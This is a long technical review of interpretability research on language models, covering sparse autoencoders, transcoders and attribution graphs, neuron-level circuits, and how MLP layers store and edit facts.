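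### Random models and half-random dictionaries

In another test, researchers train a dictionary on a randomly initialised transformer, which has learned nothing. Heap and others reported in 2025 that such dictionaries can still get plausible automatic descriptions. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that the labels described patterns in the text when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model.

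Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2. Dictionaries for the random model could again score well on automatic descriptions, but most of their latents did not reappear with a different seed, whereas a large group of latents for the trained model did. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one when description scores could not. This answers the objection that dictionaries find nothing specific to a trained model, but they may still divide up its activations in the wrong way.

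Researchers can instead randomise part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, each with one of three restrictions. The first froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and the second froze the encoder weights at theirs. The third, the mildest, let each decoder direction move only while its cosine with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

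The mildest version matched or came close to ordinary dictionaries on every test. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary dictionaries, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It did as well or better in a test of whether changing latents can edit one fact about a city without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard tests aren't enough to show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

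However, this version could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder could also learn when each latent should be active. When the directions were entirely fixed, variance explained fell to 58%, and the score for editing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. The results are therefore a stronger objection to the tests than to dictionaries, and Korznikov and colleagues present them that way too.

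The tests on artificial data give a more direct reason for concern, because the true features were known. The data packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while the TopK version recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was not impossible. Real features surely differ in frequency, and the rare ones may be those that a safety researcher wants to find.

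### Dictionaries against simpler tools

A dictionary might be useful even if its latents aren't the model's units. Researchers test this by comparing it with simpler methods, especially a linear probe trained on the activations themselves, on a practical task such as detecting a concept. Latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack, and the reconstruction error may contain information that the task needs. A dictionary can therefore outperform the probe only by presenting the information in a more convenient form, which may help when there are few labelled examples.

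In an early comparison on 61 classification tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the best single latent predicted the answer much better than the best single coordinate of the residual stream. This baseline is easy to beat, because a single coordinate need not correspond to anything meaningful.

Later results were less favourable. Korznikov and colleagues list three negative findings from 2025. They cite a probing study by Kantamneni and others as evidence that dictionaries generalise poorly across tasks, and work by Wu and others and by Smith and others in which dictionaries did badly in practical applications. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who took part in the probing study, had previously worked on gated SAEs, so not all the criticism comes from long-standing sceptics of the method.

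Korznikov and colleagues' experiments show why a dictionary's success at detecting a concept can mislead. For each concept, they used the one latent that best distinguished examples of it from other text. At one sparsity level, an ordinary dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70, and so did one whose directions stayed at their random starting values. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

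Better dictionaries don't necessarily do better on classification tasks. Delisle and Tan's most important latents became far more reproducible when they removed the dominant direction, but average accuracy on four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point. Removing the direction helped more with interventions. They tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five latents, without the intervention also responding to a noun that wasn't the subject. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking of latents, but it worked in 37.5% of cases with dictionaries that lacked the dominant direction. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, the improved rate was still below 10%.

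One reply is that these comparisons test the wrong use of dictionaries. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using them to find concepts that people haven't thought of. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already have the concept in mind. Suppose a company wants to know why users prefer some of a model's answers to others. It could use a dictionary to find the latents that are more active on the preferred answers, and one of them might respond to apologies. The company could then label some apologies, train an ordinary probe, and test whether apologies affect which answers users prefer.

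For this purpose, a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis that people can check, and it doesn't matter much whether the model computes with the same unit. Dictionaries can therefore be useful even if probes outperform them on known concepts, but their incompleteness is still a problem, because people can't check a hypothesis that no latent suggests. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds each contain some interpretable latents that the others lack, so it makes sense to search with several.

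## Tracing computation through MLP layers

Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would only re-encode an MLP layer's output, without showing how the layer computes it. Suppose a dictionary for the residual stream has an active latent for "Dallas" just before an MLP layer, and a dictionary for the layer's output has an active latent for "Texas". The layer may have produced the second from the first, but the path between them runs through all of the layer's neurons. Each neuron's response to "Dallas" depends on what else is in the residual stream, so the effect of one latent on the other changes from text to text.

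Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders in 2024 to get around this problem. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

### The loss, for one layer and for all of them

Let *x* be the residual stream that enters the layer and *y* the layer's output. A transcoder computes

$$a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

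where $a_i$ is the activation of latent *i* and $d_i$ the direction in which it writes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a loss that comes to the following for a single layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\, a_i\bigr)$$

Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is hardly larger for a very active latent than for a moderately active one, so it approximates a count of the active latents. Including the length of $d_i$ serves the same purpose as fixing that length at 1 in an SAE.

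With transcoders in every layer, the direct effect of one latent on another becomes simple. If latent *s* writes to the residual stream and a later latent *t* has input weights $e_t$, then *s* adds $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ to the input of *t*. For example, if *s* has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.6, it adds 1.2. The dot product is the same for every text, and only the activation changes. (This ignores the rescaling of the stream before each layer.)

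The cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model. Each latent still takes its input from one layer, but it has a separate output direction for that layer and for every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is the sum of what all the latents up to that layer write:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus the same kind of penalty, which treats all of a latent's output directions as one long vector.

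The extra outputs are there because models often repeat a signal in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to latents in the first layer. In an example with capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The shorter path is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other over several layers. If the model works that way, the cross-layer version fails to show this reinforcement.

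Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%. The researchers estimate that training a version with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

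They then ran the research model with all of its MLPs replaced. On test tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Agreement is probably higher on easier tokens, so this figure doesn't mean that the replacement fails on half of ordinary text. But it is wrong often enough that a researcher can't rely on it to reproduce the particular answer they want to explain.

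### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt and reproduces the original model's output exactly. An attribution graph describes how the parts of the replacement model affect each other.

1. They replace the MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder and record which latents are active at each position.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values the original model had on this prompt.
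3. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. These differences are the error nodes. They affect later nodes, but the graph has no explanation of where they come from.
4. They calculate the edges, working backwards from the predicted token.
5. They prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

The edge from node *s* to node *t* is

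$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from the output directions of *s* to the input weights of *t*. A route can stay at one position or pass through attention heads, which are linear once their patterns are frozen. The input to each latent is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. That the local model gives the right output is no evidence for the graph, however, because the error nodes guarantee it.

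Pruning requires a measure of how much each node matters, including its indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If *A* is now the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In a made-up graph, the output gets 75% of its input from one latent and 25% from an error node. The latent gets 60% of its input from the prompt tokens and 40% from another error node. The tokens' influence on the output is therefore 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the two error nodes account for the other 0.55. The replacement score is the tokens' total influence, and it is 1 only if no error node contributes.

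For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders that had the same total number of latents. Even the better graph therefore traces only about three fifths of the influence on the answer back to the words in the prompt.

The default pruning settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The pruned graph for one acronym still had 55 nodes. Researchers then group the remaining latents by hand, because many of them have nearly the same role.

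### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph, from the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might associate Dallas directly with Austin.

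The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" latents, which make the model name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" latents together activated latents that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly changed the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

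They then took the latents for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places. When the substitute was not a US state, they sometimes had to activate the new latents more strongly to change the answer.

The swap is better evidence than the suppression experiments because it tests for a particular new answer, whereas a crude disturbance can also make a model stop outputting "Austin". As Ameisen and colleagues point out, some of the other effects are nearly automatic. Suppressing a latent subtracts its output from the residual stream, so with attention frozen, any latent that takes input directly from the suppressed one must change roughly as the graph predicts. The informative results are the effects two or more steps away and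 the model's answer.

### Why addition takes an intermediate step

Researchers can see what MLP layers compute more exactly in addition, because they can check a latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found two main kinds of pathway in Haiku. One kind handles the last digits, where a latent responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and activates latents for sums that end in 5. The other kind estimates the size of the sum, and the two together give 95.

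The latent for "6 plus 9" acts like an entry in a lookup table. A single latent couldn't recognise all sums ending in 5 directly from the two numbers, because its input *g* is a sum of separate contributions from each number. For any four numbers,

$$g(x, y) + g(z, w) = g(x, w) + g(z, y)$$

Suppose a latent is meant to detect that a sum is 5, so *g* exceeds its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. By the equation, *g* must also exceed the threshold for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the latent wrongly activates for a sum of 4 or 6. An MLP neuron in a standard layer has the same limitation, so the model needs a step between receiving the two numbers and representing their sum.

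Suppressing the latents for the final 6 left the tens digit unchanged but changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 changed the answer to 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 and 6. The team also mislabelled several latents before checking them on all the sums. It took the "6 plus 9" latent for one that detects sums ending in 5. For most of what a language model does, researchers have no complete list of inputs to check a label against.

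### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, by their own judgement, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, has since published joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

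Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can't show why a head attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph for Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the interesting computation happens in attention.

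On unusual text, most nodes can be error nodes. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is worrying for safety work because people who try to trick a model often write unusual text.

A graph also contains only active latents, although an answer can depend on a latent being inactive. In Haiku, latents for familiar people suppress latents for "can't answer". To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know to look for the inactive "can't answer" latents.

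Feature splitting also affects the graphs. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them, even though many latents promote the word.

The most basic doubt is whether the replacement model works the same way as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. They also perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged considerably after more layers, especially in the size of the changes. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

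### Sparse feature circuits and a weak baseline

These problems would matter less if transcoders were clearly better than the model's own neurons, which need no training and have no reconstruction error. Part of the evidence that they are better came from circuits for whole tasks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) built such circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, mainly for subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

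They measured the importance of a unit by its effect on the gap between the two verbs when its activation changes to the value it has on the same sentence with the other grammatical number. Running this test for every unit would take too long, so they estimated the effect from the gradient of the score *m*:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\bigl(a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}}\bigr)$$

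To improve the estimate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. They kept the units with the largest effects and set the others to their average activations.

About 100 latents and error nodes in Pythia, and 500 in Gemma, preserved most of the model's performance. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 units in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to preserve half of it. The first numbers make the dictionaries look better than they are, because each error node counts as one unit although it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream damaged performance badly, and more than removing those for attention and MLPs.

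People also used the latents to improve a classifier that was supposed to recognise professions but had learned to use gender. They picked out the latents related to gender, and ablating these made the classifier generalise better.

But Marks and colleagues used "neuron" in an unusual sense in this comparison, to mean any single coordinate of an activation vector. That includes coordinates of the residual stream and of MLP outputs, and there is little reason to expect those to mean anything individually.

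Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison with the hidden neurons of the MLP layers. They used Llama 3.1 8B, open SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, and the same agreement tasks, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Switching from output coordinates to hidden neurons was enough to remove most of the gap between neurons and SAE latents.

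RelP improves the estimate of each neuron's importance by calculating gradients in a linearised copy of the model. For example, it treats SiLU(*x*) as *x* multiplied by a constant set separately for each input, and it holds attention patterns fixed. Researchers still test the finished circuit on the original model. With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the choice almost perfectly, and ablating them removed the model's ability to make it.

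Arora and colleagues also criticise the baseline in *Circuit Tracing*, which selected neurons by how active they were rather than by their effect on the answer. A very active neuron can be irrelevant to a prediction, so that baseline may have made neurons look worse than they are.

Their neuron circuits are not easy to read, though. When they tested connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the performance on a task that only involves choosing between two forms of a verb.

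They then traced the Dallas question in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. The method selected 257 neurons, after they had excluded 12 by hand. They picked 23 of the 257 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

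### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoders give similar circuits, the transcoders may have learned the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) checked this in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to give each neuron a single input direction, although a gated neuron takes two readings of the stream, *g* and *u*. When *g* is large and positive, SiLU(*g*) is about *g*, so the activation is about *gu*. By the earlier identity that writes a product as a difference of squares, the activation is strongly positive when *g* + *u* is large and strongly negative when *g* − *u* is large. They treat these two cases as separate units, each with its own input direction. They call a transcoder latent a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions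 both closely match those of one such unit, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder latents for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Much of this increase occurs because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same size. Neuron features were active much more often than other latents, so they accounted for 58% of all latent activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were rare in the early layers.

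Neuron features also matched the layer's computation better than the other latents did. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the real layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone achieved the same 0.3, and all the other latents together achieved about 0.05. Most latents in this transcoder therefore helped predict the layer's output without responding to input changes as the layer does.

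As a further test, they trained pairs of transcoders for this layer that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the latents that appeared in both.

| Latents in the transcoder | Found with both seeds | Of these, neuron features | Of these, other latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
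| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most reproducible latents are neuron features and that larger transcoders find few new ones. But the last column shows that the number of reproducible latents that don't copy a neuron grew fivefold, and in the largest transcoder these were the majority of reproducible latents. They are only about 1% of all its latents, but they still outnumber the layer's 10,240 neurons. So transcoders may find some stable structure that single neurons lack, along with much that depends on the random seed.

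Results were also mixed when neurons and transcoders were compared as replacements for the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token. Without further training, this reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than using the average output every time. After they trained a linear correction to the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still higher. The neurons therefore needed some training too, but the result suggests that a transcoder can use many latents for details that hardly affect predictions.

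Transcoder latents did better than neurons at capturing narrow concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best latent for a phrase was most active on that phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when the test used only the strongest activations, but clearly harder when it sampled the full range. In one case, the word "red" activated three neurons that each had several meanings, while transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons responded only to "red". It is unclear whether the model uses such combinations.

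### Searching for groups of neurons

For both kinds of circuit so far, a researcher first chooses a task. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together on many texts, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

They took 10 million prompts and estimated, from gradients, which five neurons in each layer most affected the prediction at the last token. They connected neurons that occurred together in these lists much more often than chance would predict, and an algorithm divided the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons. They then tested the communities on another 10 million prompts, measuring the change in the predicted probabilities by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A community explains a set of layers on a prompt if it passes three tests:

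- Removing the community changes the prediction a lot.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers changes the prediction a lot.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the community leaves the prediction nearly the same.

The second test excludes layers that the prediction doesn't need, because any community would pass the third test in those layers. In every test, the researchers also kept a few neurons that are important on most kinds of text.

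One community consists of six neurons in six layers and makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On random texts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

The individual neurons were largely interchangeable. On prompts where the community passed the tests, one neuron in layer 14 restored most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it or any other single neuron from the full group of six made almost no difference. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have made all six look unimportant. But in a different community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

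The coverage mentioned earlier, 10.3% of prompts compared with 3% for a random baseline, includes every prompt on which a community explains at least one of the 30 layers searched. Coverage falls to 8.7% if the minimum is four layers and to 3.3% if it is twelve.

A language model sorted the communities by what they seemed to do. Completing common phrases and suppressing particular words accounted for about half of the explained prompts, while retrieval and computation accounted for 2.9%. Most of the explained behaviours are skills that much weaker models also have, which is consistent with Greenblatt's worry about partial explanations. But the method finds frequent behaviours more easily and can't detect mechanisms that span several positions in the text, so rarer abilities may be just as sparse.

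### From a task to a layer

The two lines of work agree most clearly on the Dallas question. The "Texas" step in Haiku could have been an artefact of how Anthropic trained its transcoder, but Arora and colleagues found neurons with the same role in another company's model without training any dictionary. They knew which groups to look for, so this was not an independent discovery. Still, if the groups had been arbitrary, changing the neurons would probably not have had the predicted effects. For such tasks, neurons now seem a reasonable place to start, at least in late layers. Transcoders may still be necessary in early layers and for narrow concepts.

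Using neurons removes the error nodes but still leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. A circuit of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B covers 0.04% of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. The test holds the other neurons at their average activations over similar sentences, which can already contain the information that a verb should come next. The score also measures only the gap between the singular and plural verb, so a neuron that makes both forms more likely by the same amount doesn't count, even if the model would never produce a verb without it.

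The neurons in the circuit may also do other things. In the Dallas circuit of Arora and colleagues, the "Dallas" group includes a neuron whose description is mainly about Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words that end in "un". Their contribution to this question is clear, but their descriptions show that they also respond to other texts, and the circuit doesn't show what they do there. Transcoder latents have the same problem. The "Michael Jordan" group of Ameisen and colleagues includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

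Finding more circuits would reveal some of these other roles, but a layer can compute many more functions than it has neurons, using the same weights for all of them. The thousands of communities that Shilov and colleagues found don't establish what any one neuron does either, because each division of the network assigns a neuron to only one group, even though that neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

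## Stored facts and how short an explanation can be

One neuron may take part in many mechanisms because MLP layers have to hold a huge number of separate facts. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model must have learned "Seattle", since no rule of language would produce it. If MLPs consist largely of such facts, even a perfect explanation of them would be very long. This problem is separate from superposition, because a layer with one neuron per fact would have no superposition and each neuron would be easy to label, but the explanation would still need a label for every fact.

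### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading an MLP layer as a memory. They call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value. The better an input matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads.)

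Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles to find out what the keys respond to. Graduate students inspected the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

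The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the word right after the passage that most activated the neuron. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance, so some neurons predict what follows their pattern.

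However, a single neuron rarely determines the layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual neuron. The layer may still work as a memory, but people can't read its contents one neuron at a time.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared such neurons with dictionary latents on standard tests. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers for known concepts reached an accuracy of 0.83 with neurons and 0.85 with latents. A randomly initialised transformer scored 0.80, so this test is weak evidence of what training has stored.

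### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Dai and others made the stronger claim that a few "knowledge neurons" hold a particular fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They found these neurons by using integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the answer's probability. Setting the two to five highest-scoring neurons to zero made the model less likely to give the answer.

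In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". These words agree with nouns by a general rule, so the method can't establish that the neurons it finds store facts.

Causal tracing, which Meng and others introduced in the same year, looks for the layers involved:

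1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and run it again. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token.

The score is the share of the lost probability that the restored outputs bring back:

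$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

The effect, averaged over many facts, is largest in early to middle MLP layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar region, at the last token of the subject's name, in four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Two other methods, one of which disables MLPs, gave the same location.

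Meng and others used this result to design ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the output matrix of one MLP layer. Let *k* be the neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name, and let *v*\* be an output that would make the model give the new answer. A simplified version of the edit is

$$W' = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{(v^* - W_{\text{out}}\,k)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The edited matrix $W'$ satisfies $W'k = v^*$ and produces the same output as before for activations perpendicular to *k*. ROME also uses statistics about other subjects to limit side effects. Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once.

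Tracing results barely help predict how well an edit will work in a given layer, although people often took the success of these edits as confirmation that the edited layer had stored the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it picks out. But ROME achieved on average at least 96% of the possible improvement in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

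Editing one layer can change the model's answer even when another layer supplies the fact, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream and the edited layer's output can outweigh the other's. So a successful edit shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the old answer came from that layer.

Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for a prompt ending "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. The evidence therefore supports a broad region of layers for facts on average, but not a particular layer for each fact.

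The edits are narrower than a change of belief would be. Niu and colleagues cite a study in which edits carried over to paraphrases about 90% of the time, but to consequences only about 50% of the time. For example, an edit that changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard should also change the city where he was a student from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues found that ROME also failed when they reversed a fact or used synonyms. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

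The dispute is partly about what to call knowledge. If a model stores "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, editing one would leave the other unchanged. The model would still be storing facts, but in an even longer table. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) also points out that editing research concentrates on facts of this form because they are easy to test, so the results may not extend to other things a model learns.

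### Looking up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to work out how a model's weights look up a stored fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, identifies whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The task requires the whole name, because many people have the first name "Michael" or the last name "Jordan".

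The Google DeepMind team divided the computation into three stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport.
3. Later attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The team could describe the last stage almost completely. The main copying head is in layer 16, and multiplying its output-value matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a probe for the three sports. When they replaced the rest of the model with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed the text before the name and the attention heads after the first two layers, they could still read the sport after layer 6 with about 85% accuracy.

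The middle stage therefore consists of five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. The Google DeepMind team's simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognise names. For instance, a neuron that is active only when "Michael" and "Jordan" both appear could write all the facts the model stores about Michael Jordan.

Several experiments contradicted this. The layers depended on each other's outputs, although neurons that recognised whole names directly would not need to. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan were also mostly different from those that mattered for another. To test the neurons themselves, the team compared activations *a* on four kinds of name:

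$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael Smith}) - a(\text{Keith Jordan}) + a(\text{Keith Smith})$$

The result is zero if a neuron merely adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds specially to the combination. Among neurons that directly affected the sport, a median of 23% of this response arose in the neuron's own activation function. Most of it was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

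The team's other hypothesis was that early MLPs scramble each full name into an almost random vector, and later MLPs look up that vector. Scrambling would help because, as in the addition example, a neuron that only sums separate contributions from the first and last names can't fire on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also firing on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

The layers did break up these sums considerably. But if they had only scrambled them, the sport would have stayed hidden until the lookup began, whereas probes could read it increasingly well from layer to layer. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. The strong version of the hypothesis was therefore wrong. The team found it very hard to refute a weaker version, in which the early layers do some scrambling and some lookup.

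One neuron in layer 5 did respond more to baseball players than to others. Replacing its activation with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On other text, it also responded to "External" in "External Links". The neuron was a useful clue, but it didn't explain how the five layers identify 1,500 people.

### Why the search for intermediate steps stopped

In a later post, the Google DeepMind team argued that readable intermediate steps may not exist. When a network learns a general rule, it can use properties that many examples share. An image classifier, for example, can detect edges before it recognises objects. A network recalling an athlete's sport has no shared property to detect if the name contains no clue about the sport.

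A table of activations can still describe any neuron exactly on a finite list of names. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The layer's output is a sum of such tables, which training has adjusted so that the total favours the right sport. But reading the tables doesn't help anyone understand the lookup, because they only repeat the activations. For a pure memorization task, the team argued, the only available explanation of this kind is the complete table of inputs and answers.

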